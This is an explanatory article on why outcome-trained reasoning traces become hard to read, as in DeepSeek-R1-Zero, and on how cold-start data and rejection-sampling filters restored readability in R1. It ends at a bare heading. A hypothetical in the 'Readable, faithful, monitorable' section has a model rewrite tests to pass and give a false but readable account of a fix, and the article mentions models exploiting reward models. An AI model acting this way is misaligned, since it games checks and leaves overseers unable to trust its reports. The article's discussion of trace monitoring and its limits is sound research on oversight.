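# Cold-Start Data and Rejection-Sampling Filters as Ways to Keep AI Reasoning Readable

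## Why reasoning trained on outcomes can become hard to read

Cold-start data and rejection-sampling filters are two methods for keeping the written reasoning of AI language models readable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers improve that reasoning largely by rewarding correct final answers. Reasoning trained this way can become hard for people to follow. It may switch languages partway through, repeat odd words, or give familiar words new meanings. The best-documented case is that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its more readable successor, DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

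### How a reasoning model learns

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program draws one. A base model has learned these probabilities from a very large body of text and has had no further training. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or trace, before its final answer. In the trace it sets up the problem, calculates, checks and sometimes starts again. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can use the trace as scratch paper whether or not it also explains the answer to a reader.

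Developers have two main ways to change what a base model writes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example texts to make each next token in those texts more probable. If the examples include traces, the model also learns to reproduce their wording. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from examples. A scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the answer with the known solution; for a coding problem, it runs the code against tests. Researchers often call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

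DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which grades a model's answers against one another. For each question the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in DeepSeek's runs. The algorithm scores them all and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Two constraints keep training stable. One limits how far a single update can move the model. The other is a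 KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy, the reference model.

The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces a stray Chinese phrase in a successful trace as strongly as the calculation that solved the problem.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero to see how far reinforcement learning could go without human examples of reasoning. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold a model back, so they skipped supervised fine-tuning and started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model. A short template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. An accuracy reward checked the answer, and an equally weighted format reward checked that the reasoning was inside its markers. Neither reward depended on how readable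 the reasoning was. DeepSeek-AI also kept learned reward models (neural networks that score text) out of this training because it had seen models exploit their flaws in long runs.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so the KL penalty kept R1-Zero close to recent versions of itself and only loosely tied to the base model. The experiment succeeded on its own terms, with accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rising from 15.6% to 77.9%.

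During training, R1-Zero's traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start, and "wait", almost absent early on, spiked after step 8,000. In one published trace, the model stops partway through some algebra, writes that it has reached an "aha moment" and goes back to the beginning. A reader can follow that, but DeepSeek-AI also reports poor readability and language mixing, with English and Chinese sometimes alternating within a single trace. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, and after the reasoning it gave only the result, without explaining how it got there.

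It is hard for outsiders to judge how bad this was. DeepSeek-AI says the mixing happened "occasionally". A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong about strange reasoning traces, has read traces from many models and recalls R1-Zero's as much more legible than those of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. R1-Zero is probably best seen as a moderate, well-documented case.

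DeepSeek-AI says the pre-training data "might be the cause" of the language mixing, since DeepSeek-V3-Base learned mostly from Chinese and English text. The reinforcement-learning questions were also all in Chinese or English. This explains which two languages appeared better than it explains the timing, because the base model had the same bilingual background before reinforcement learning began. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied Chinese–English reasoning models and identified RLVR as the training stage that introduces the mixing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites earlier evidence of a related pattern in other languages, in which reasoning drifts back towards the model's dominant language under GRPO-style training. Bilingual data therefore seem to be a precondition for the mixing, while something in the later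 training seems to trigger it.

### Four candidate causes

One possible explanation is that the outcome reward ignores wording. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) contrasts RLVR with fine-tuning. When a developer fine-tunes a model on question, trace and answer together, the model cannot stray far from human language without doing worse at the task. RLVR puts no such pressure on the trace. The result is language drift, in which the text becomes non-standard or ungrammatical, is occasionally illegible, and sometimes uses terms whose meaning has shifted. Developers do compute the reward without regard to wording, but it is a hypothesis that this alone is enough to produce bad text. Without pressure to stay close to human language, a model's wording could change in many directions or not change at all.

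The stock example of drift is a phrase from one of o3's traces, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One commenter under *the unintelligibility is ours* doubts that such text is more efficient than English, since it repeats a word, and attributes it to the lack of any incentive to write like a human. According to another commenter, who had worked on an analysis of o3's traces, the degenerate repetitions came almost entirely from safety training applied after the main reinforcement learning, while the main stage caused a subtler shift in what words meant. Another possibility raised in the thread is that o3's oddities came from a flawed set-up, and that better training would have produced both clearer text and better answers. The commenters did not settle the question, partly because outsiders rarely know what pressure a company has put on its models' traces.

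Exploration may also make reasoning harder to read. Reinforcement learning needs variety among the sampled answers, and some of those answers will contain junk. If an odd token turns up by chance in a trace that still reaches the right answer, training makes that token more likely. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the research programme SPAR, tested this on two small models trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens come up more often. At a temperature of 1.5, with an added bonus for unpredictability, the smaller model kept or improved its accuracy on grade-school word problems while its text filled with scraps of code and words from unrelated scripts. At 1.3, or without the bonus, the junk almost disappeared. On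 a larger and harder set of problems, a temperature of 1.5 produced junk even without the bonus, and some remained when the researchers later sampled at the ordinary temperature of 1.

The nonsense in these traces didn't visibly contribute to the answer, and the coherent steps around it were enough to reach it. So exploration can put unreadable text into a trace, and reinforcement learning can leave it there. But DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero at a temperature of 1, and the SPAR researchers call their higher settings somewhat unrealistic. Their experiment therefore shows a possible way for reasoning to become unreadable more than it explains what happened in R1-Zero.

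Reasoning may become hard to read because the model develops a shorthand. If training penalizes length, a model might learn to drop articles, then verbs, then whole steps. One commenter on o3 describes its traces from before safety training this way, as private notes that evolved over time. This explanation fits R1-Zero badly, because its reward included no length penalty and its traces got longer. The SPAR researchers also failed to produce a working shorthand on purpose. They rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for keeping close to a token budget. In a short run with budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, it answered the 10-token problems in about 270 tokens of ordinary prose, with accuracy only slightly lower. In a longer run with a budget of 50, it learned to hit 50 tokens almost exactly and mostly stopped calculating. One trace notes that the speeds of two runners are known, then twice states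 a wrong answer of 14 metres. These experiments used small models and one style of reward, so larger models may still manage to compress their reasoning.

A reader of the SPAR write-up trained a 4-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions and penalised traces that fell outside a target length. When the target was long, the language turned strange, apparently because the model was padding. The logs are gone, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that pressure to write longer traces can spoil the text, just as pressure to shorten them can.

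The last possible explanation is that the unusual text helps the model reason. When Li and colleagues forced their bilingual models to reason in one language, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell by 5.6 percentage points. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a given language switch would help or hurt, and using it to steer the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points. They conclude that language mixing is a strategic behaviour, but their evidence does not quite establish this. Blocking tokens that a model has learned to use may disrupt it even if those tokens have no special value for reasoning, much as a speaker stumbles when told to avoid a common word. Some switches also hurt accuracy, which is the only reason the classifier is useful.

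These explanations can also reinforce one another. A commenter on the SPAR project expects models to start using gibberish because it is already there and occasional use earns more reward than none. If so, text that began as noise could start to affect the answer later in training, and experiments that stopped at different points would give different results about whether it had any effect. Nobody in that exchange had tested the idea. For R1-Zero, the reward certainly did not depend on wording, and the bilingual data are a plausible source of material for the hard-to-read reasoning, but the rest remains open.

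### Readable, faithful, monitorable

A trace that people can read does not necessarily show them what the model is doing. Suppose a user asks in English for a program that passes a set of tests, and the model rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. The trace might describe a careful fix in clear English, which the user could read but which would be false. It might instead describe the rewriting accurately in Chinese, which this user cannot read, though software that can process Chinese could still flag it.

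Legibility is how easily a person or another model can follow a reasoning trace. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace reflects what determined the answer. Monitorability is how reliably an observer can infer properties of the model's behaviour from the trace, so it varies with the observer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. The paper instead measures legibility and what it calls coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer.

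Outcome rewards also do not guarantee that a trace influences the answer or that an outside checker can reach the same answer from it, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found. Even readable text may become less useful to an observer as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a trace and how far they can control what a trace contains. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they led the company to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

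### Two ways to measure legibility, and what they miss

The simpler measure is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. A 400-word trace with 40 words in Chinese, written for an English question, scores 0.9. DeepSeek-AI added this fraction as a language-consistency reward when it trained R1. The measure is easy to compute and hard to dispute, and it detects the language mixing that R1-Zero was known for, but little else. The phrase about disclaiming and illusions is entirely in English, so it would score 1, as would a fluent trace in which half the terms had changed their meaning. The measure also penalizes foreign words that belong in the trace, as in a translation exercise.

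The alternative is to use another language model as a judge. Emmons and colleagues wrote instructions for such a judge, which scores legibility and coverage from 0 to 4 each. Their example is a right triangle whose short sides are 3 and 4. Here is how some possible traces fare when the question is in English and the final answer, 5, is correct.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
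| Full derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Clouds in the shape of the numbers, and a bird that sings "5" | 2 | 2 |

The German trace gets 0 because the rubric is meant for a reader who knows only the language of the question. Emmons and colleagues made it this strict on purpose, since a monitor should notice an unexpected change of language.

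Emmons and colleagues tested their judge on good traces that they had spoiled by encoding the text, swapping in nonsense words or changing language every few words. Legibility scores fell to half of the maximum or lower, which shows that the judge can spot the kinds of damage its designers thought of. They acknowledge that they do not know all the ways in which real traces may go wrong. A capable judge may also follow text that a tired human could not, so which steps a trace can omit and still score well depends on the judge's abilities. Traces from Qwen3 235B, an open model from China, averaged 97% for legibility with one Google model as judge and 94% with a smaller one. The SPAR project used a different scale, from 0 to 100, which combined English usage, grammar, word choice, ease of reading and wordiness into one number. Scores from different judges are therefore a poor basis for comparing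 models across studies. Emmons and colleagues also advise against training on their scores, since a model might learn to raise its scores without becoming clearer.

Some researchers test legibility by whether a weaker model can use the trace, instead of imagining a human reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each trace off at successive points, gave the opening part to a small model with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and recorded whether it could finish the problem. Their main measure of transfer utility is the average success rate over all the cuts. A second measure tracks whether the help comes steadily through the trace or all at once, to catch traces that give the answer at the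 start.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh of twelve on the main measure. Across all twelve, more accurate models tended to have somewhat lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39), but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, came first and third. On mathematics, small monitors raised fewer false alarms about errors when the traces came from models with high transfer utility. On the science questions, that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, perhaps because small models lack the facts to check such reasoning at all. Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, and people may find the traces that helped small models boring, since those traces also tended to be long.

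*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a weaker, frozen "junior" model in training. The junior can take over from the stronger model between words, so the stronger model's reward depends partly on whether the junior can continue from its text. The paper measures how far the stronger model's token use departs from the junior's and how well the junior predicts each next token. After this training, the stronger model's vocabulary stayed closer to the junior's than after ordinary GRPO.

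### Two repairs

Unreadable reasoning annoys users, and DeepSeek-AI says that user experience was its main reason for wanting to make R1 more readable. It also threatens a means of oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a model reasons in human language, people can monitor it for an intent to misbehave, though imperfectly.

DeepSeek-AI used both cold-start data and rejection sampling to make R1's reasoning more readable, at different points in training. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the base model on cold-start data, a small set of curated, readable traces, so that the model already wrote readable reasoning when it began training for correct answers. After a round of reinforcement learning, it used rejection sampling. It took a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, drew several answers to each question and kept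 only the correct ones. It then removed traces that mixed languages or were otherwise hard to read, and used the rest for another round of fine-tuning.

Both methods work through examples, and reinforcement learning usually resumes afterwards. If its reward still ignores wording, the readable style may fade again, and how quickly it fades determines whether the developer has fixed the problem or only postponed it. The effect on performance depends on which of the proposed causes makes the reasoning hard to read. Removing filler should do no harm, but if Li and colleagues are right about mixed languages, some of the text that a filter discards was helping the model reach its answers.

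## How cold-start data is made and what fine-tuning on it does

DeepSeek-AI made R1's cold-start data mainly from the output of R1-Zero, the model whose reasoning it wanted to make readable. It sampled R1-Zero's answers, discarded the bad ones, rewrote the rest with the help of people and a second model, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the result. R1 therefore inherits none of R1-Zero's weights, and at this stage it can learn from R1-Zero only through the edited text. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025, gives the fullest account of the process.

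### From raw samples to training examples

DeepSeek-AI began with thousands of varied questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times at a temperature of 1.0, which the company calls relatively high. The resulting variety leaves more to choose from during later filtering. DeepSeek-AI then kept only correct answers in a readable format.

DeepSeek-AI checked mathematics answers with sympy, an open-source algebra program. Sympy parses the final answer and compares it with the reference as an expression, so 2(x + 1) can match 2x + 2. To check code, the company needed tests. It collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition sites whose original tests are not public, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate new ones. It used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, then selected the tests that caught known incorrect solutions.

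The readability checks were cruder. DeepSeek-AI mentions rules that detect repetition and mixed languages but gives no threshold for either. These rules can catch a trace that loops or keeps switching between English and Chinese, but not one that skips a step.

Next, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, refined the surviving text. One of its instructions was to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." This seems redundant after a filter for mixed languages, and DeepSeek-AI does not explain it. The filter may have removed only the worst cases, or some traces may have been entirely in the wrong language.

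V3 also wrote a summary to follow each trace, since R1-Zero had given only the bare result. For the summary, DeepSeek-AI instructed V3 to write a clean, concise solution in the language of the question, without adding reasoning or conclusions of its own or trying to solve the problem itself. DeepSeek-AI published only the sentence about translation from its instructions for rewriting the traces, so outsiders cannot tell whether V3 also had to preserve every step of the reasoning.

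Human annotators first converted some traces into what the supplement calls a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek-AI put the original and converted traces into a prompt as examples, and a language model, presumably V3, rewrote more traces to match. People then checked the rewritten traces for quality and consistency. This method spreads the annotators' style without requiring them to rewrite every trace, but it also copies any quirks in their examples. DeepSeek-AI does not report how many traces people rewrote, or whether the checkers compared each new version with the original.

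Some of the data did not pass through R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI had V3 answer simple arithmetic questions by imitating short worked examples, because a model that has seen only long competition solutions might write pages of reasoning about 1 + 1. In one of the examples, the reasoning for 5 + 4 is three sentences long. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* also mentions trying other sources, such as asking models directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification.

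None of this needed much computing. Creating the fine-tuning data for R1 took about 5,000 GPU hours, including the far larger set that DeepSeek-AI built later from a reinforcement-learning checkpoint. At the company's assumed rental price, those hours cost $10,000, out of $294,000 for training R1-Zero and R1. The $10,000 doesn't include the annotators' labour.

### One trace, before and after

Suppose the question, in English, is how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. The answer is 40. Here is an invented trace at each stage.

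| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw sample | Multiples of 3: 33. Of 5: 19. 15 的倍数: 6. 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Wait, 不对, not both, 应该再减 6. 40. Check below 16: 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. List 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12. OK. 40. |
| After translation | Multiples of 3: 33. Of 5: 19. Multiples of 15: 6. 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Wait, that's wrong, not both, must subtract 6 again. 40. Check below 16: 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. List 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12. OK. 40. |
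| After rewriting | Okay, I need the numbers below 100 that are multiples of 3 or 5 but not both. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers are on both lists, and I don't want them on either, so I take 12 away from 52 and get 40. Let me check that on a smaller range. Below 16, the same method gives 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, and the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12. That matches, so the answer is 40. |
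| Added summary | Below 100 there are 33 multiples of 3, 19 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both. The count is 33 + 19 − 2 × 6 = 40. |

The raw sample's final answer matches the reference, so it passes the correctness check, and it does not repeat itself. A strict language filter would still discard it, and the data would lose a correct solution. If R1-Zero mixed languages more on some kinds of problem than on others, the data would lose more examples of those kinds. With a looser filter, the sample goes on to V3.

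Translation makes the trace readable to someone who knows only English, but it forces a choice between meanings. The Chinese word 应该 can mean "ought to" or "probably", so translating it as "must" turns what may have been a guess into a firm statement. The English version also hides that the model switched languages just as it found its mistake. If mixing languages helps a model reason, as the study of bilingual models in the previous section argued, the switch was a clue to how the model worked.

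The rewriting changes more, adding a reason for subtracting 12 that was only implied in the raw trace and dropping the wrong total of 46. A reader of the third version can't tell that the model nearly stopped at a wrong answer. A careful annotator might have kept the false start, since DeepSeek-AI wanted traces that included reflection and verification, but an editor aiming for smooth prose is likely to remove it.

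The new model learns from the edited text to write in a conversational style on problems for which no raw version exists, and it uses its own sentences to work through those problems. The edited text therefore serves as training material, not just as a readable version of R1-Zero's reasoning, and the new model can't learn from it anything the editing removed. A later section covers whether the new model's own traces show how it reaches its answers.

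### The fine-tuning itself

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a similar cold start for other models and gives its objective in one line. Training maximises the average, over all examples, of

log π(z, y | x)

where x is the question, z the trace, y the answer and π the probability that the model assigns. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and every word of the trace counts. If most examples begin with "Okay, I need", the model learns to begin that way, whether or not it helps anyone find the answer. An outcome reward has no such term for wording.

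DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base for two to three epochs (passes through the data), using batches of 128 examples, each up to 32,768 tokens long. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell along a cosine curve to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The company says only that the dataset contains "thousands" of examples. If it had 5,000, one epoch would take about 39 updates and three would take about 117. By comparison, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps.

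The effect was still large. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1-Zero with Dev1, the checkpoint this stage produced. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, rose from 46.6 to 71.7. The score on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, rose from 53.6 to 77.0. Scores on the hardest mathematics fell, which a later section discusses. None of the benchmarks in this comparison measures how readable the traces are, so the evidence that this stage made them readable is indirect.

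### Several jobs for one dataset

Cold-start examples do several things at once, though writers often treat readability as their purpose. The most obvious way they improve legibility is by matching the language of the trace to that of the question. DeepSeek-AI also put a summary after the marked-off reasoning, so readers know where to find a clean explanation. This format makes the response easier to read, but the trace itself can still be a mess.

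Using "I" has even less to do with legibility, since "we subtract 6" is as easy to follow as "I subtract 6". DeepSeek-AI had R1 write "I" more often than R1-Zero did because it found that users consider such reasoning more intuitive and engaging.

Reflection habits mainly concern a model's ability. DeepSeek-AI preferred traces that start by working out what the problem asks, then reason in detail and check the result. Li, Cao and colleagues (*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, 2025) tested which features of such traces a model needs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, then repeated the training with damaged copies of the traces. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

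| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Intact traces | 66.3% |
| All reflective keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| A third of reasoning steps deleted | 62.3% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% |

Fine-tuning still worked when the training examples lacked the word "wait" or contained a lot of false arithmetic, but the steps had to be in a sensible order. When the researchers deleted two thirds of the steps, the trained model imitated the style of careful reasoning, using reflective keywords 45 times as often as the original and writing nine times as much, but it was less accurate than before training.

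This means someone rewriting traces can change much of the wording as long as they keep the attempts, reversals and checks. Dropping the wrong total of 46 from one example loses little, but making similar cuts throughout would move the data towards the deleted-steps condition. However, the experiment measured accuracy after fine-tuning alone, and later reinforcement learning may recover some of what the examples failed to teach. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, the cold start helped models imitate reasoning skills, but reinforcement learning was needed to turn those skills into measurable gains.

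The remaining job of cold-start data is to stabilize training, which is unrelated to readability. In January 2025 DeepSeek-AI gave this as the reason for the whole cold-start stage, saying it was meant to prevent an unstable early phase when reinforcement learning starts from a base model. Part of the difficulty is that a question teaches the model nothing if its attempts are all wrong or all right. A model that already knows how to set out an answer and check it should waste fewer attempts. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that reason about images as well as text, likewise calls the quality of cold-start data critical to stable reinforcement learning. But R1-Zero started from the same base model as R1 without cold-start data and still learned well, so for DeepSeek the stage was more of a convenience than a necessity.

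### A product decision, with two admissions

By September 2025 DeepSeek-AI had shifted its emphasis to user experience. In the supplement it calls the motivation for the cold start "primarily product-driven" and does not give oversight as a reason. This motivation affects what counts as a good rewrite. Someone monitoring a model for mistakes or bad intentions would want to keep the hesitation and the wrong total, even if they looked awkward, while a product team has reason to edit them out.

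The company also concedes that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It adds that the vivid reasoning reflects heuristics that DeepSeek engineered, and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down the paper's anthropomorphic descriptions after comments from reviewers. One reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, worries in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that lay readers will assume a model with the right answer must have followed the right process. Friendly phrases like "let me check that" in a trace encourage this assumption, and in R1's case annotators introduced the friendly tone.

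DeepSeek-AI also acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", meaning people's existing ideas of how to reason. Editing the traces may discard some of that potential. In January the company had said nearly the opposite, listing better performance than R1-Zero's as an advantage of designing the data around human priors. Both could be true, since R1 had further training after the cold start and the potential of the raw reasoning is only a possibility. But the company did not publish a test of what, if anything, was lost by converting the traces to a human style.

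### Why a few thousand examples are enough

A few thousand examples are very little text beside the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3, yet they change how the model writes on questions unlike any of them. The usual explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023), where they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples with varied questions and a uniform answering style. The hypothesis holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which of its possible formats to use. If so, the base model can already write first-person English reasoning because it has read plenty of it, and the examples only make that style the default.

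Their results fit the idea. The researchers rated 45% of the model's answers excellent on 20 requests unlike anything in its training data, compared with 50% on a random sample of 50 requests. The training data had no conversations of more than one turn, and adding 30 made the model much better at them. In separate tests on a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers both helped, while more examples of the same kind did little. DeepSeek-AI likewise chose diverse questions and one consistent style.

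*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how little information such a change needs by looking for short programs that adapt a pre-trained model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, was enough to bring one 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2% on grade-school word problems. None of the pre-trained models in the study scored above 30% without adaptation.

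But the hypothesis explains style better than ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and sorted their mistakes by type. Errors of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They also compared a model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 math word problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of a set of such problems and the model trained on word problems solved 46.5%, yet a language model judge preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time.

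The most direct evidence on reasoning traces comes from Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and fine-tuned it on 100 mathematics solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in the requested language almost every time for Thai and Telugu and about 80% of the time for Japanese, but its accuracy fell.

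Another of their experiments suggests why so few examples can have such a large effect. Instead of training the model, they started its trace with one sentence, in the user's language, stating that it would think in that language. For a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, this raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46.3% to 97.9%. A model continues in the style of the text before it, including text it wrote itself. Fine-tuning may therefore need to change only the first few words reliably for the rest of the trace to follow.

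Fine-tuning can also have a more general effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations, the numbers they compute internally as they process text, before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found a consistent difference even on unrelated web text. Adding that difference back into the model made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. The researchers attribute the difference to a concept that all the examples share, and found that mixing in unrelated data mostly removed it. R1's cold-start examples share a voice and a layout while their questions vary, so a similar shift could explain why the voice appears everywhere. Nobody has shown this for R1, and the researchers warn that broader fine-tuning may work differently.

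A constant shift would explain R1's voice better than its choice of language, because the right language depends on the question. R1's language matching generalized less than its voice did. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that R1 may reason in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese, and Qi and colleagues found that the full model tends to think in English even when told to think in French. The annotators wanted the trace to be in the same language as the question. If their questions were all in Chinese or English, like those DeepSeek-AI used for reinforcement learning, the examples would fit a narrower rule covering only those two languages equally well.

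## Filtering a reinforcement-learning checkpoint's samples and retraining the base model

After the cold start, DeepSeek-AI ran a round of reinforcement learning until accuracy on reasoning tasks stopped improving. The resulting checkpoint reasoned well, but the company found its output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", even though this round already included the language-consistency reward. DeepSeek-AI then collected the checkpoint's best answers and trained DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on them, rather than trying to repair the checkpoint.

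### The 800,000 examples

The checkpoint answered each question several times, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the correct answers. It does not report how many samples it drew per question. Earlier reinforcement learning had used only reasoning questions that a program could mark. DeepSeek-AI now added others, and for some of them DeepSeek-V3 compared the checkpoint's answer with a reference. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* prints the grading instructions in full. They do not mention readability, but they define a correct answer as one that matches the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, without errors or omissions, so the check may have removed some answers with gaps on those questions.

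A separate filter removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. DeepSeek-AI gives no thresholds and does not say how many correct traces the filter removed. All three tests concern how a trace looks, so they could reject a trace whose long paragraphs are clear. The test for code blocks seems to apply to formatting more than to code. In one published example, about writing a dictionary class, the trace contains several lines of Python as plain text, and only the answer that follows has a formatted block.

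DeepSeek-AI does not describe rewriting these reasoning traces, whereas people and a second model reworded much of the cold-start data. The published mathematics example is consistent with this, since the model tries a geometric picture, switches to calculus, then writes that its result "seems too simplified" and checks the steps again.

About 600,000 reasoning examples remained after filtering. DeepSeek-AI added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and answering factual questions, partly by reusing V3's fine-tuning data.

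| Domain | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

For some of the non-reasoning questions, DeepSeek-AI asked V3 to write a trace in short paragraphs, with a conversational tone and no Markdown formatting, that began by working out what the user needed. Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy. Greetings such as "hello" got no trace. These traces are readable because of the instructions given to V3, not because the checkpoint's samples were filtered.

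### Starting again from the base model

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two epochs of fine-tuning on this data. With batches of 128, that is about 12,600 updates, compared with perhaps a hundred for the cold start. As in the cold start, the new model received only text from its predecessor, not weights. If the checkpoint had picked up a habit of switching to Chinese in geometry problems, and the filter removed every trace with that habit, the new model would have no examples of it to copy. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the same text would have meant suppressing a habit already in its weights. The new model may still start mixing languages on its own, as R1-Zero did.

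Fine-tuning on text alone can transfer a great deal of ability. DeepSeek-AI also fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The one built on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored 47.0% when trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates R1. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned on it. They used the improved model to write the next set, but started each round of fine-tuning from the original model to avoid overfitting. STaR drew one answer per question, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws several. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) credits four groups with proposing variants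 of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, including the developers of Meta's Llama 2. The Llama 2 developers collected samples only from their largest chat model and trained the smaller ones on them, so passing filtered text from one model to another also predates R1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts rejection sampling among the most widely used and least documented methods in its field.

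*AdaSTaR* (2025) calls retraining the original model "resetting" and continuing from the latest model "accumulating". *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on programming problems, using one of Google's PaLM 2 models. Both did about equally well on problems like those in the training data, but resetting did substantially better on a different programming benchmark. Singh and colleagues had chosen resetting to limit drift from the base model because they were worried about lost ability on other tasks, not about strange text. DeepSeek-AI does not explain why it reset, though the same argument applies to any habit that reinforcement learning leaves in the weights.

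### How much unreadable text gets through

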